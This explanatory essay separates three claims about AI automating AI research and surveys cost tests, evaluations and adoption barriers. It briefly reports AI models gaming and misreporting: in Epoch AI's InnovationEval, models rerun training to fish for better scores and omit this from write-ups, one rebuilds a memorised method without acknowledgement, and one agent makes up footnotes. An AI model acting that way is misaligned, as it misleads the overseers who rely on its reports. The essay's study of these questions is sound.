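# Automatable, Automated, Accelerating: Three Different Claims about AI Doing AI Research

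## What goes into AI research, and three claims about automating it

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, inventing and testing training methods, writing code, designing hardware, and building tools for the models to use. For most of the field's history, people did all of it. By 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies, run many of the experiments, and propose some of them. This has revived an old speculation that machines able to improve machines would set off a runaway process. The speculation contains three claims, one about what AI could do, one about what it does, and one about the pace of progress afterwards. Writers often switch between these claims without distinguishing them.

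### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. In the essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divide the work of building one into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also cite a more detailed list of tasks from a small qualitative study: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. They warn that there is little data on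 what the work consists of.

A typical improvement might begin when someone suspects that a model would learn faster from differently filtered data. An engineer, or an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), writes the code for the change. The laboratory trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares them. If the gain looks real, the team tries again at a larger scale, where some gains vanish. Changes that still help go into the training run for the next frontier model. Staff then use that model for the next round of research, often before the public can.

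AI can contribute at any of these points. Toner and colleagues report that one company employee told the workshop he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. In an Anthropic project of April 2026, agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It says ideas as significant as the Transformer (the architecture behind current frontier models) arrive years apart. Anthropic has an insider's view of this work, but it is also arguing that much of it is automatable.

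### Measuring the work

Much AI research finds ways to reach the same capability with less computing power (compute). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. In the paper's simplest example, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so the figure doesn't cover the skills people use models for. It also doesn't account for the fact that some algorithmic gains depend on the scale of training.

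A model's capabilities depend on both algorithmic efficiency and training compute, so a company can get a better model by finding more efficient algorithms or by spending more on compute.

AI research uses training compute to produce the final model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including any that work as researchers. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and 90 percent into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on inference in research, but they cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

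People are the other main input. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, and that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. Headcount is only a rough measure of research labor, since not every employee does research.

The same economists combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one measure, research effort. Its growth is the average growth of the inputs, weighted by what the laboratory spends on each. Suppose a laboratory spends 40 percent of its research budget on people and 60 percent on experimental compute, and in a year expands its staff by 10 percent and its compute by 30 percent. Its research effort grows by about 22 percent. The weights make sense if the laboratory spends its money well, shifting it between salaries and chips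 until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research either way. A bolder assumption is that every kind of effort builds on the existing stock of ideas in the same way. This allows the record of human research to stand in for the record of AI research, which hardly exists yet. Cunningham and colleagues concede that nobody understands well how people and AI systems differ as researchers.

The last tool is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If 1 percent more experimental compute gives a laboratory 0.4 percent more algorithmic improvement per month, the elasticity of improvement with respect to experimental compute is 0.4. If the elasticity stays at 0.4, doubling the compute multiplies the monthly improvement by 2 to the power 0.4, or about 1.32. Elasticities can change as an input grows. Once chips are plentiful and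 good ideas are scarce, more chips may add very little.

### Good's argument of 1965

The discussion started with an argument that uses no such numbers. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

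The argument moves from "could" in the premise, which concerns what the machine is able to do, to "would" in the conclusion, which concerns what happens. Good's abstract has the same jump: "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". For the conclusion to follow, somebody has to set the machine to the task or the machine has to take it up, and the passage gives no reason to expect either. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing premise, that every machine in turn does what it is capable of. He qualifies the steps of his own version with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He lists three kinds: disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

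If nothing of the kind intervenes, the process still has to repeat. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good only implies this repetition, in which the first machine builds a second and the second builds a third. Even an endless chain of machines may add little intelligence overall. Chalmers imagines a 10 percent gain in intelligence that yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but the compounded gains never take any machine more than about 21 percent beyond the starting point. To exclude such cases, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the most promising one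 to challenge.

Good may still be right about the outcome, but his short passage only asserts it, in a paper mostly about meaning, memory and assemblies of neurons. Later critics have challenged this assertion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that Good and his successors expect to follow.

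### Definitions that keep the steps apart

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists writing in September 2026, give the steps separate names. Research and development is automatable when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. It is hard to know how to test for that ability, and even a clear pass would not show that AI was doing the research. Automatability "does not imply automation", they add, because regulation or slow diffusion of the technology could keep people employed in research that AI could do.

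Toner and colleagues use "automation" for any use of AI that accelerates AI research, so a helpful coding assistant counts. In the stricter sense, automation means that AI actually does research work that people used to do, and full automation means that AI does all of it.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a claim about pace. Cunningham and colleagues use the term to mean that AI systems are sufficient to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in exogenous inputs, which are inputs from outside the feedback loop, such as human labour and training compute. Acceleration here means that the growth rate itself rises. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in successive years is not accelerating in this sense, because it doubles every year. It would accelerate if each doubling took less time than the last. Whether acceleration would continue with staff and chips held constant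 depends on the elasticities around the loop. Frontier companies have been adding both, so a steepening curve of capabilities does not by itself establish the claim.

In the same paper, an intelligence explosion is a stronger claim still, that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers shows with simple arithmetic how this is mathematically possible. If one doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Modellers expect their equations to stop matching reality before that point. He also shows that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date, so self-sustaining acceleration does not entail an explosion in the strict sense. Many authors, including Toner and colleagues, use "intelligence explosion" more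 loosely to mean extremely rapid growth.

These definitions leave out the best-known phrase on the subject, "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues use it in their title but avoid it as a technical term, because people have used it in several ways, often inconsistently. They observe that if it means a technology contributes to its own improvement, it could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Two of them sorted current usage in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All the usages involve some feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some writers count any such feedback, others require it to be strong enough for growth faster than exponential, and others require fully autonomous growth.

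This confusion can make companies appear to disagree about the facts when they may not. According to the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. In the same period, Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". Anthropic meant an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, whereas OpenAI's remark makes sense if weaker feedback is enough.

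Technical papers add further meanings. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists uses of "self-improvement" ranging from a model revising its own answer, to training on data the model generated, to agents rewriting their own code, to systems that conduct AI research by themselves. The meaning of "self" also varies. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications and continues working in its revised form. A model that helps a company build a different, later model would arguably not fit that description, but Ord counts it, even if the gains soon taper off.

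### The three claims, and a laboratory where only one holds

AI research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. It is automated when AI actually does the work. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress keeps getting faster without growth in people, compute or other outside inputs.

Tarn, an invented laboratory, has 300 researchers. Its newest model can match them on every kind of improvement they make, from filtering data to devising architectures, and an improvement costs the same whether the model or a researcher produces it. The first claim is therefore true of Tarn. The second is false because the research directors give the model routine coding but still have people choose, run and judge nearly all the experiments, partly from habit and partly because the board wants a named person responsible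 for every change. The third is also false. Tarn tripled its algorithmic efficiency in each of the past two years, but it also doubled its staff and its chips each year. When money runs short and Tarn holds both constant, its efficiency doubles in the first year and rises by half in the second.

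## When AI research counts as automatable: equal results at equal cost

In the Tarn example, the new model matched the human researchers at equal cost by stipulation. For a real model, someone has to test whether it does. The definition from Cunningham and colleagues has three conditions (autonomy, equivalent results and equal cost), and each can be read strictly or loosely.

### What the definition requires

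Autonomy comes in degrees. In July 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. People decided that Luna should exist and wrote the prompt, but that seems compatible with autonomy, since a research director also sets goals for human staff. Research does not seem autonomous when people rescue the project halfway or tell the model which of its ideas to pursue.

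"At least equivalent" doesn't specify which researchers AI should be compared with. Of 18 people who answered an Anthropic survey about its model Claude Mythos Preview, 4 thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on its scaffolding, the software and instructions around a model. METR (2026) cites the survey in a July note on measuring AI's research ability, and considers such answers useful but hard to turn into numbers. An entry-level researcher is also a weak standard if most progress comes from a few exceptional people. The improvements have to be equivalent too. A trick that speeds up one small model is worth less than one that also works on the next frontier model, even if both give the same immediate gain.

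The cost has to include everything a laboratory pays for a result it can use. For an AI researcher, that means inference, experiments, failed attempts and the hours people spend checking the output. For a human, it means salary, experiments and failed ideas. Inference alone is now a substantial cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its median researcher's use of AI in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, twice the cost of eight hours of a junior researcher's time at the wage METR assumes, though OpenAI presumably runs its own models for less than it charges customers. Because the definition requires equal cost, a fall in the price of inference could make research automatable without any improvement in the model.

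### The price of a usable result

Suppose an agent's attempt at an improvement costs $2,000 in inference and experiments, plus $1,500 of a researcher's time to check it, and one attempt in four is usable. A usable result then costs an average of 4 × $3,500, or $14,000. A person produces an equivalent result for $20,000, including dead ends, so the work passes the cost test. If only one attempt in eight is usable, the cost doubles to $28,000 and the work is no longer automatable, even though the quality of the usable results hasn't changed.

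In general, a usable result costs the price of an attempt plus the price of checking it, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. In this example, the agent breaks even with the person at a success rate of 17.5 percent. At one in eight, the attempts alone would cost $16,000, which is still less than the person, but checking adds $12,000 and makes the agent more expensive. A model that reports its own failures honestly needs less checking, so it could pass the test at a success rate at which a less honest model fails.

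METR has tried to measure both sides in dollars using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 GPUs as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The scale is tiny by frontier standards, but the Muon optimizer, a training method invented for NanoGPT, has since spread to far larger models.

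METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind each accepted change. The interviews and estimates together suggested that a 1 percent speed-up takes around 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed, so the figure includes at least some of that time. It leaves out their GPU bills, which were small, at $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records.

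METR then had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the person would achieve more for the same money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, and rejected others as brittle. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had 32 GPUs available throughout and probably used them wastefully.

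On this one problem, a laboratory with $3,000 to spend would do about as well using Opus 4.8 as hiring a person. With $10,000, it would do better to hire the person. This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a person needs $10,000 for a 1 percent gain, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if $1,000 is enough, it falls to $120. METR also counted only model calls and GPU time as the agents' costs, leaving out the cost of the people who re-ran and judged the solutions.

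### Many weak researchers or one strong one

Even if an agent beats a person at a budget of $1,000, running it ten times doesn't yield ten times the gain. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which agents can find only certain types of improvement, the low apples. They pick these quickly, and a second agent of the same kind finds none left. The speedrun fits this model. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them permutations of a few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

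Repeated attempts do help when each has an independent chance of success and checking the results costs little. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty has a 90 percent chance of at least one success in 45 attempts. But at $3,500 per attempt, as in the earlier example, each success would cost $70,000 on average. More attempts also won't help if the agent never produces the kind of idea a problem needs.

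The human record of the speedrun is also evidence against simply adding more researchers. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90 percent of the total speed-up. Persistence may explain some of this, since the top contributors submitted many records, and a contest on one small model may not resemble a frontier laboratory. Still, many average contributors have not replaced the best ones there. Cunningham and colleagues mention AI researchers' "lack of taste", meaning poor judgement about which ideas to pursue, as one reason human labour could remain the bottleneck.

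### Doing most of the tasks

AI may match people at most research tasks without matching them at research as a whole. To see which tasks AI can do, Epoch AI's staff divided the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). They modelled the list on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs. One category, "Run", covers watching training runs for problems, maintaining large computing clusters and keeping the service to customers stable.

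Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1 it is occasionally convenient, and at 2 it speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly does. At 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Only a 5 clearly satisfies "autonomously". The ratings are the staff's judgement. They mix what AI can do with how people use it, and they don't include costs. Epoch AI points out that the list describes research as humans do it. AIs doing research might not need a memo summarising key takeaways, and might make progress in ways the list leaves out.

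Agents' abilities are uneven. OpenAI estimates from internal measurements that agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An improvement usually needs all its parts to work, and writing and running code flawlessly can't make up for a badly chosen experiment, so the average of these rates is a poor guide to how agents would do on whole projects.

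Within AI research, AI has advanced furthest in programming. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, and concludes that AI can now automate a major component of AI research. That leaves the other components, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains why this remainder can be larger than it looks. Once AI takes over a task, the difficulty moves to another, often one nobody had thought to list. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than its staff do, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

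### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposes thresholds for research as a whole on the blog Planned Obsolescence. They rest on a thought experiment about how far a field's output would fall if it lost all its people, or all its machines. In every major sector, losing all the people would always have cut output by 100 percent, since machines such as combine harvesters sit idle without people to run them.

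AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make progress without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Cotra compares this last stage to chess, where a human partner now hinders a computer.

A hypothetical laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, and 40 with people alone. If the AI alone could make 5, it would be adequate but far from parity. At 60 it would have passed parity, though the laboratory would still make 40 percent less progress without its people. At 80 it would meet Cotra's earlier definition of full automation, under which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent. Above 100 it would reach supremacy. The progress people could make alone and the progress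 AI could make alone need not add up to 100, because each makes the other more productive.

The equal-cost definition is close to parity, and METR also connects the two. If agents were at least as cost-effective as people at every budget, across all of frontier AI research, there would be no expenditure horizon, and many definitions of automated research would be met, including Cotra's parity. But parity compares the people and AI a field actually has, regardless of cost. A laboratory that spends ten times as much on AI as on salaries could reach parity with AI that achieves much less per dollar than people do. Conversely, a model could pass the equal-cost test without bringing a laboratory to parity, if the laboratory runs so few copies that losing them would hardly matter. Supremacy is a stricter standard than equal cost, because people who are no more cost-effective than AI may still add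 something to a joint team.

Adequacy is the hardest threshold to observe because, as Cotra notes, nobody would bother to hand research over to AI that could barely do it. She doubts that AI has reached even this point, but would not be totally shocked to learn that it had.

### Where AI already beats people

AI agents have most clearly outperformed human experts on problems that can be scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, which agents worked on in a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect. Another is an Anthropic project from April 2026, in which agents looked for ways to train a stronger model using a weaker one to supervise it. In a third, agents improved the tools and instructions that an automated experiment loop runs on.

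When an AI agent beats a human score on a research benchmark, the significance depends on how long the people had. METR observes that most benchmarks of AI research report either no human score or only the score people reach in 8 or 40 hours. Beating 40 hours of expert work is an achievement, and AI may well be the cheaper researcher at that budget. But on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, and PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate published papers, agents led at small time budgets and fell behind at larger ones. Frontier laboratories have spent years on their training methods and have long since found the gains available in the first 40 hours. A fixed human score also cannot show whether the winning agent would keep improving with more money.

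Reports of individual successes are not enough to calculate the cost of a usable result, because that also depends on the number of failures. In an April note on AI contributions to the speedrun, METR (2026) warned that the public record contains only the ideas that worked, and that models may have seen relevant ideas in their training data.

### Tests of open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues wanted questions with no automatic score and no answer on the internet. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model credit,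 additional GPU credit and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their opening hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned the ambitious ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, and presented the weak negative results as findings. In the persona project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. When AI reviewers objected to the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. They also left most of their money unspent. R&D World gives the totals as $1,130 and $1,235.

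Two rejections are weak evidence about an agent's success rate. An agent whose papers passed one time in four would have both of two papers rejected 56 percent of the time, and a one-in-four success rate was enough to beat the person in the example above. The reviewers' comments are stronger evidence than the count, because they described work well short of the standard and because a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding had nearly all the same failings. But the reviewers knew that the papers came from AI, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. According to R&D World, members of the core team also disclose that they are publicly known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is imminent.

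The study capped the agents' budget but put no price on the months of human work behind the original papers, so it tests for equal results but not equal cost. Kirgis and colleagues also do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores, which agents do far better. If it is mostly the latter, their result, like that of any similar test, matters less for the pace of progress.

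Epoch AI chose a task between the two, in which the approach was open-ended but the result could be measured. In its InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*), agents had to invent a post-training method as good as one that humans had recently published. The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Reinforcement learning on code or mathematics usually gives a model one score per attempt. The self-distillation method also uses feedback that explains why an attempt failed, such as an error message, and turns it into a more detailed training signal without a separate teacher model.

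GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training slower. At similar running times, the part of Sol's method that stayed within the rules achieved 15 percent, and that part appeared to copy earlier techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. The comparison is demanding because the human method is an idea that worked. Owen and Bye do not report how often a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours would produce an equally good idea, or what that would cost.

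Their most useful finding for the cost test is that both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left the repeats out, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which is the expense that made the agent fail the cost test in the one-in-eight example.

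A third kind of test uses ordinary work. In February 2026 a member of Epoch AI's staff gave agents three of the group's own tasks: rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters, writing a newsletter article from supplied data, and moving a finished article onto two websites. None of the results was usable. Claude Code built a working interface, but it lacked some features and many of its predictions differed widely from the original model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that, even after about forty comments in two rounds, the staff member preferred to rewrite it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text onto one of the sites and made up the footnotes. The staff member put the chance that AI would succeed by the end of 2026 at 10 percent for the interface and the publishing, and 5 percent for the article. These judgements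 came from one person who spent 30 to 60 minutes trying each task, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Yet GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks, so a laboratory choosing its AI researchers by benchmark could have missed the gap between benchmark results and usable work.

### Newer models and ageing tests

On the speedrun, the expenditure horizon rose from zero for two models of August 2025 to thousands of dollars for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on those that take four to eight. In the worked example, a rise from 13 to 35 percent would cut the price of a usable result from about $27,000 to $10,000, making the agent cheaper than the person.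 A given kind of work can therefore become automatable within a few months.

The tests also become less useful as models improve, because a model may have memorised the paper it is tested against. When Epoch AI ran InnovationEval on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both showed signs of having memorised the human paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, which suggests that they still had difficulty carrying out a known idea, but their scores don't measure their ability to invent one.

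Access is another obstacle. According to R&D World, Kirgis and colleagues could not fully test Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits what the model will do on frontier AI research. Outsiders may be measuring less than the developer's own staff can use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's review of public models from late November, found that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure even as they grow. Shadow evaluations can at least draw new questions from the papers researchers are always writing. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology has announced plans to repeat these evaluations regularly, though each one takes days of work from the few people who know the answer.

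## Why people may go on doing research that AI could do

A model could pass every one of these tests and people might still not give it the work. The adoption gap is the difference between the work AI could do at equal or lower cost and the work people give it. At Tarn, the gap came partly from habit and partly from a board that wanted a named person responsible for every change. Laws and public opposition can widen it. But even a laboratory that faces no such pressure and cares only about results and money may have good reasons to keep people on research that AI could do.

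### Equal cost gives no reason to switch

If an agent and a person each produce an improvement for $20,000, a research director saves nothing by replacing the person and has to pay for the switch. If the agent's price falls to $18,000, but moving a team's work to agents costs $1 million in new tools, severance pay and lost time, the agents have to produce 500 improvements before the laboratory breaks even. A laboratory that expects a much better model in a few months may also delay the switch, although it has less reason to wait once its tools can swap one model for the next.

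Much of the effort of switching to AI goes into the work around the task, such as reviewing the AI's output. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it can be merged. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it is useful but would have missed most of them.

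Staff also need time to learn how far they can trust AI, and they have to reassess with each new model. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent. By May 2026, Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another Claude, had risen 50 percentage points in six months to 76 percent. An engineer who still relied on an opinion formed in November would have been far too cautious by May, though complete trust would still have been misplaced on about a quarter of these tasks.

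### The chips may be worth more elsewhere

AI researchers run on compute that a laboratory could instead use to train its next model or serve paying customers. In the earlier example, a usable result from an agent cost $14,000, of which $8,000 went on inference and experiments and $6,000 on checking. A person's result cost $20,000. If customers would pay $15,000 for the same computing time, the agent's result costs the laboratory $21,000, made up of $15,000 in lost revenue and $6,000 for checking. If the person needs little compute, the laboratory does better to sell the computing time and leave the research to the person.

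Whether this belongs to the adoption gap depends on what counts as a cost. In the laboratory's accounts the agent is cheaper, so the work is automatable and people are doing it anyway. An economist would also count the lost revenue and conclude that the work is not yet automatable. Either way, the situation can change as soon as the laboratory gets more chips or decides that research matters more than sales. The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months, so a company can evidently move its chips quickly when it wants to.

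### People still add to the total

A laboratory can automate its research without dismissing anyone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. People and AI are interchangeable on the rest. Neglecting any task slows the research as a whole. The model measures AI labour in researcher-equivalents and assumes that the laboratory divides people and AI among the tasks to maximise research output.

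At first, AI can do only some of the tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. As AI becomes able to do more, a laboratory with L researchers and a fixed amount X of AI labour has to spread that AI labour more thinly. Once the share of tasks AI can do passes X/(L + X), each automatable task would get less labour than each task reserved for people. Researchers then go back to doing some of the work that AI could do, until every task gets the same amount of labour. From then on, research capacity is L + X.

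With 5,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 20,000, the turning point is 80 percent. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the remaining 10 percent takes 2,500 people, a tenth of the total labour of 25,000. The other 2,500 researchers do work that AI could do, because all the AI labour is in use on other tasks. If AI can do all the tasks, all 5,000 researchers do work that AI could do, but dismissing them would still cut the laboratory's research capacity by 20 percent.

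If AI does the work of 5 million researchers, the same 5,000 people supply about 0.1 percent of the labour. So this reason to keep them weakens as AI labour outgrows the staff. It weakens sooner if the laboratory could get more research by spending their salaries on AI. At equal cost, one researcher's salary buys one researcher-equivalent of AI labour, but if AI becomes twenty times cheaper, the same salary buys twenty. That assumes the laboratory can get the chips. A chip shortage could keep people in research well after AI labour became cheaper than theirs.

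Human researchers also use compute for their experiments. Once AI would use that compute better, keeping human researchers could lower the laboratory's output. Cotra calls this stage supremacy. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so it gives no estimate of when this stage would begin.

### Telephones, cameras and X-rays

Telephone switching is a well-documented case of delayed automation. Inventors had built machines that connected calls without an operator by the early 1890s, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s. Operators had at one time made up more than half its workforce. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) finds that AT&T took nearly a century to automate this function because almost every other part of the business depended on the manual switchboard.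 AT&T first had to adapt the company and the technology to each other, and even then automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. AT&T moved faster once it was ready. It mechanised over half of the American network between 1920 and 1940, according to *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by the same economists.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Svanberg, Li and colleagues, also identifies small markets as an obstacle. It estimates where computer vision would pay for itself. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. Across the American economy, only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks were attractive to automate at current costs. AI could technically do the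 work behind the other 77 percent, but automating it was not worth the cost. This suggests that automation should come early where its cost can be spread widely. A frontier laboratory can spread the cost of one research agent over thousands of copies, which the bakery cannot do with its camera.

Radiology is the most cited case, but it is harder to interpret. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In 2025 Deena Mousa, writing in Works in Progress, counted more than 700 radiology models cleared by the American regulator. That same year, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000. Some of this continued demand reflects an adoption gap, since regulators and insurers have been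 slow to accept readings made without a doctor. But the models often did worse in new hospitals than in tests, and reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, so much of the job was never automatable in the sense used here.

### Whether AI companies would be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue from cases like these that AI will spread slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats inventing methods, making products and adopting those products as separate processes, each with its own speed. Factories took around forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work before electric motors were of much use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to go through something similar with AI.

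In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Cotra and Narayanan, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits the pace of progress. He also thinks that how much harm errors do explains much of why agents work well for some tasks and not others. A tool that writes a research report can make a mistake without doing much harm, whereas one that shops with the user's money cannot.

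Neither point applies strongly to most AI research. The organisation in which the AI has to learn is the laboratory itself, which has the records of its own work. A failed experiment on a small model wastes little. Errors are more serious in a frontier training run, which can take three months or more, so people will probably keep control of those launches longest.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows and the expertise to use it, and the first to automate would gain a major advantage over its rivals. The paper's co-authors include Hinton and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who have inside knowledge of these companies but also an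 interest in their reputations.

AI labour can also grow faster than a company can hire. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI reached expert level at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that each frontier laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform. No company could have hired people on that scale, although an agent isn't equivalent to a researcher, so the number can't be used as X in Tadepalli's formula.

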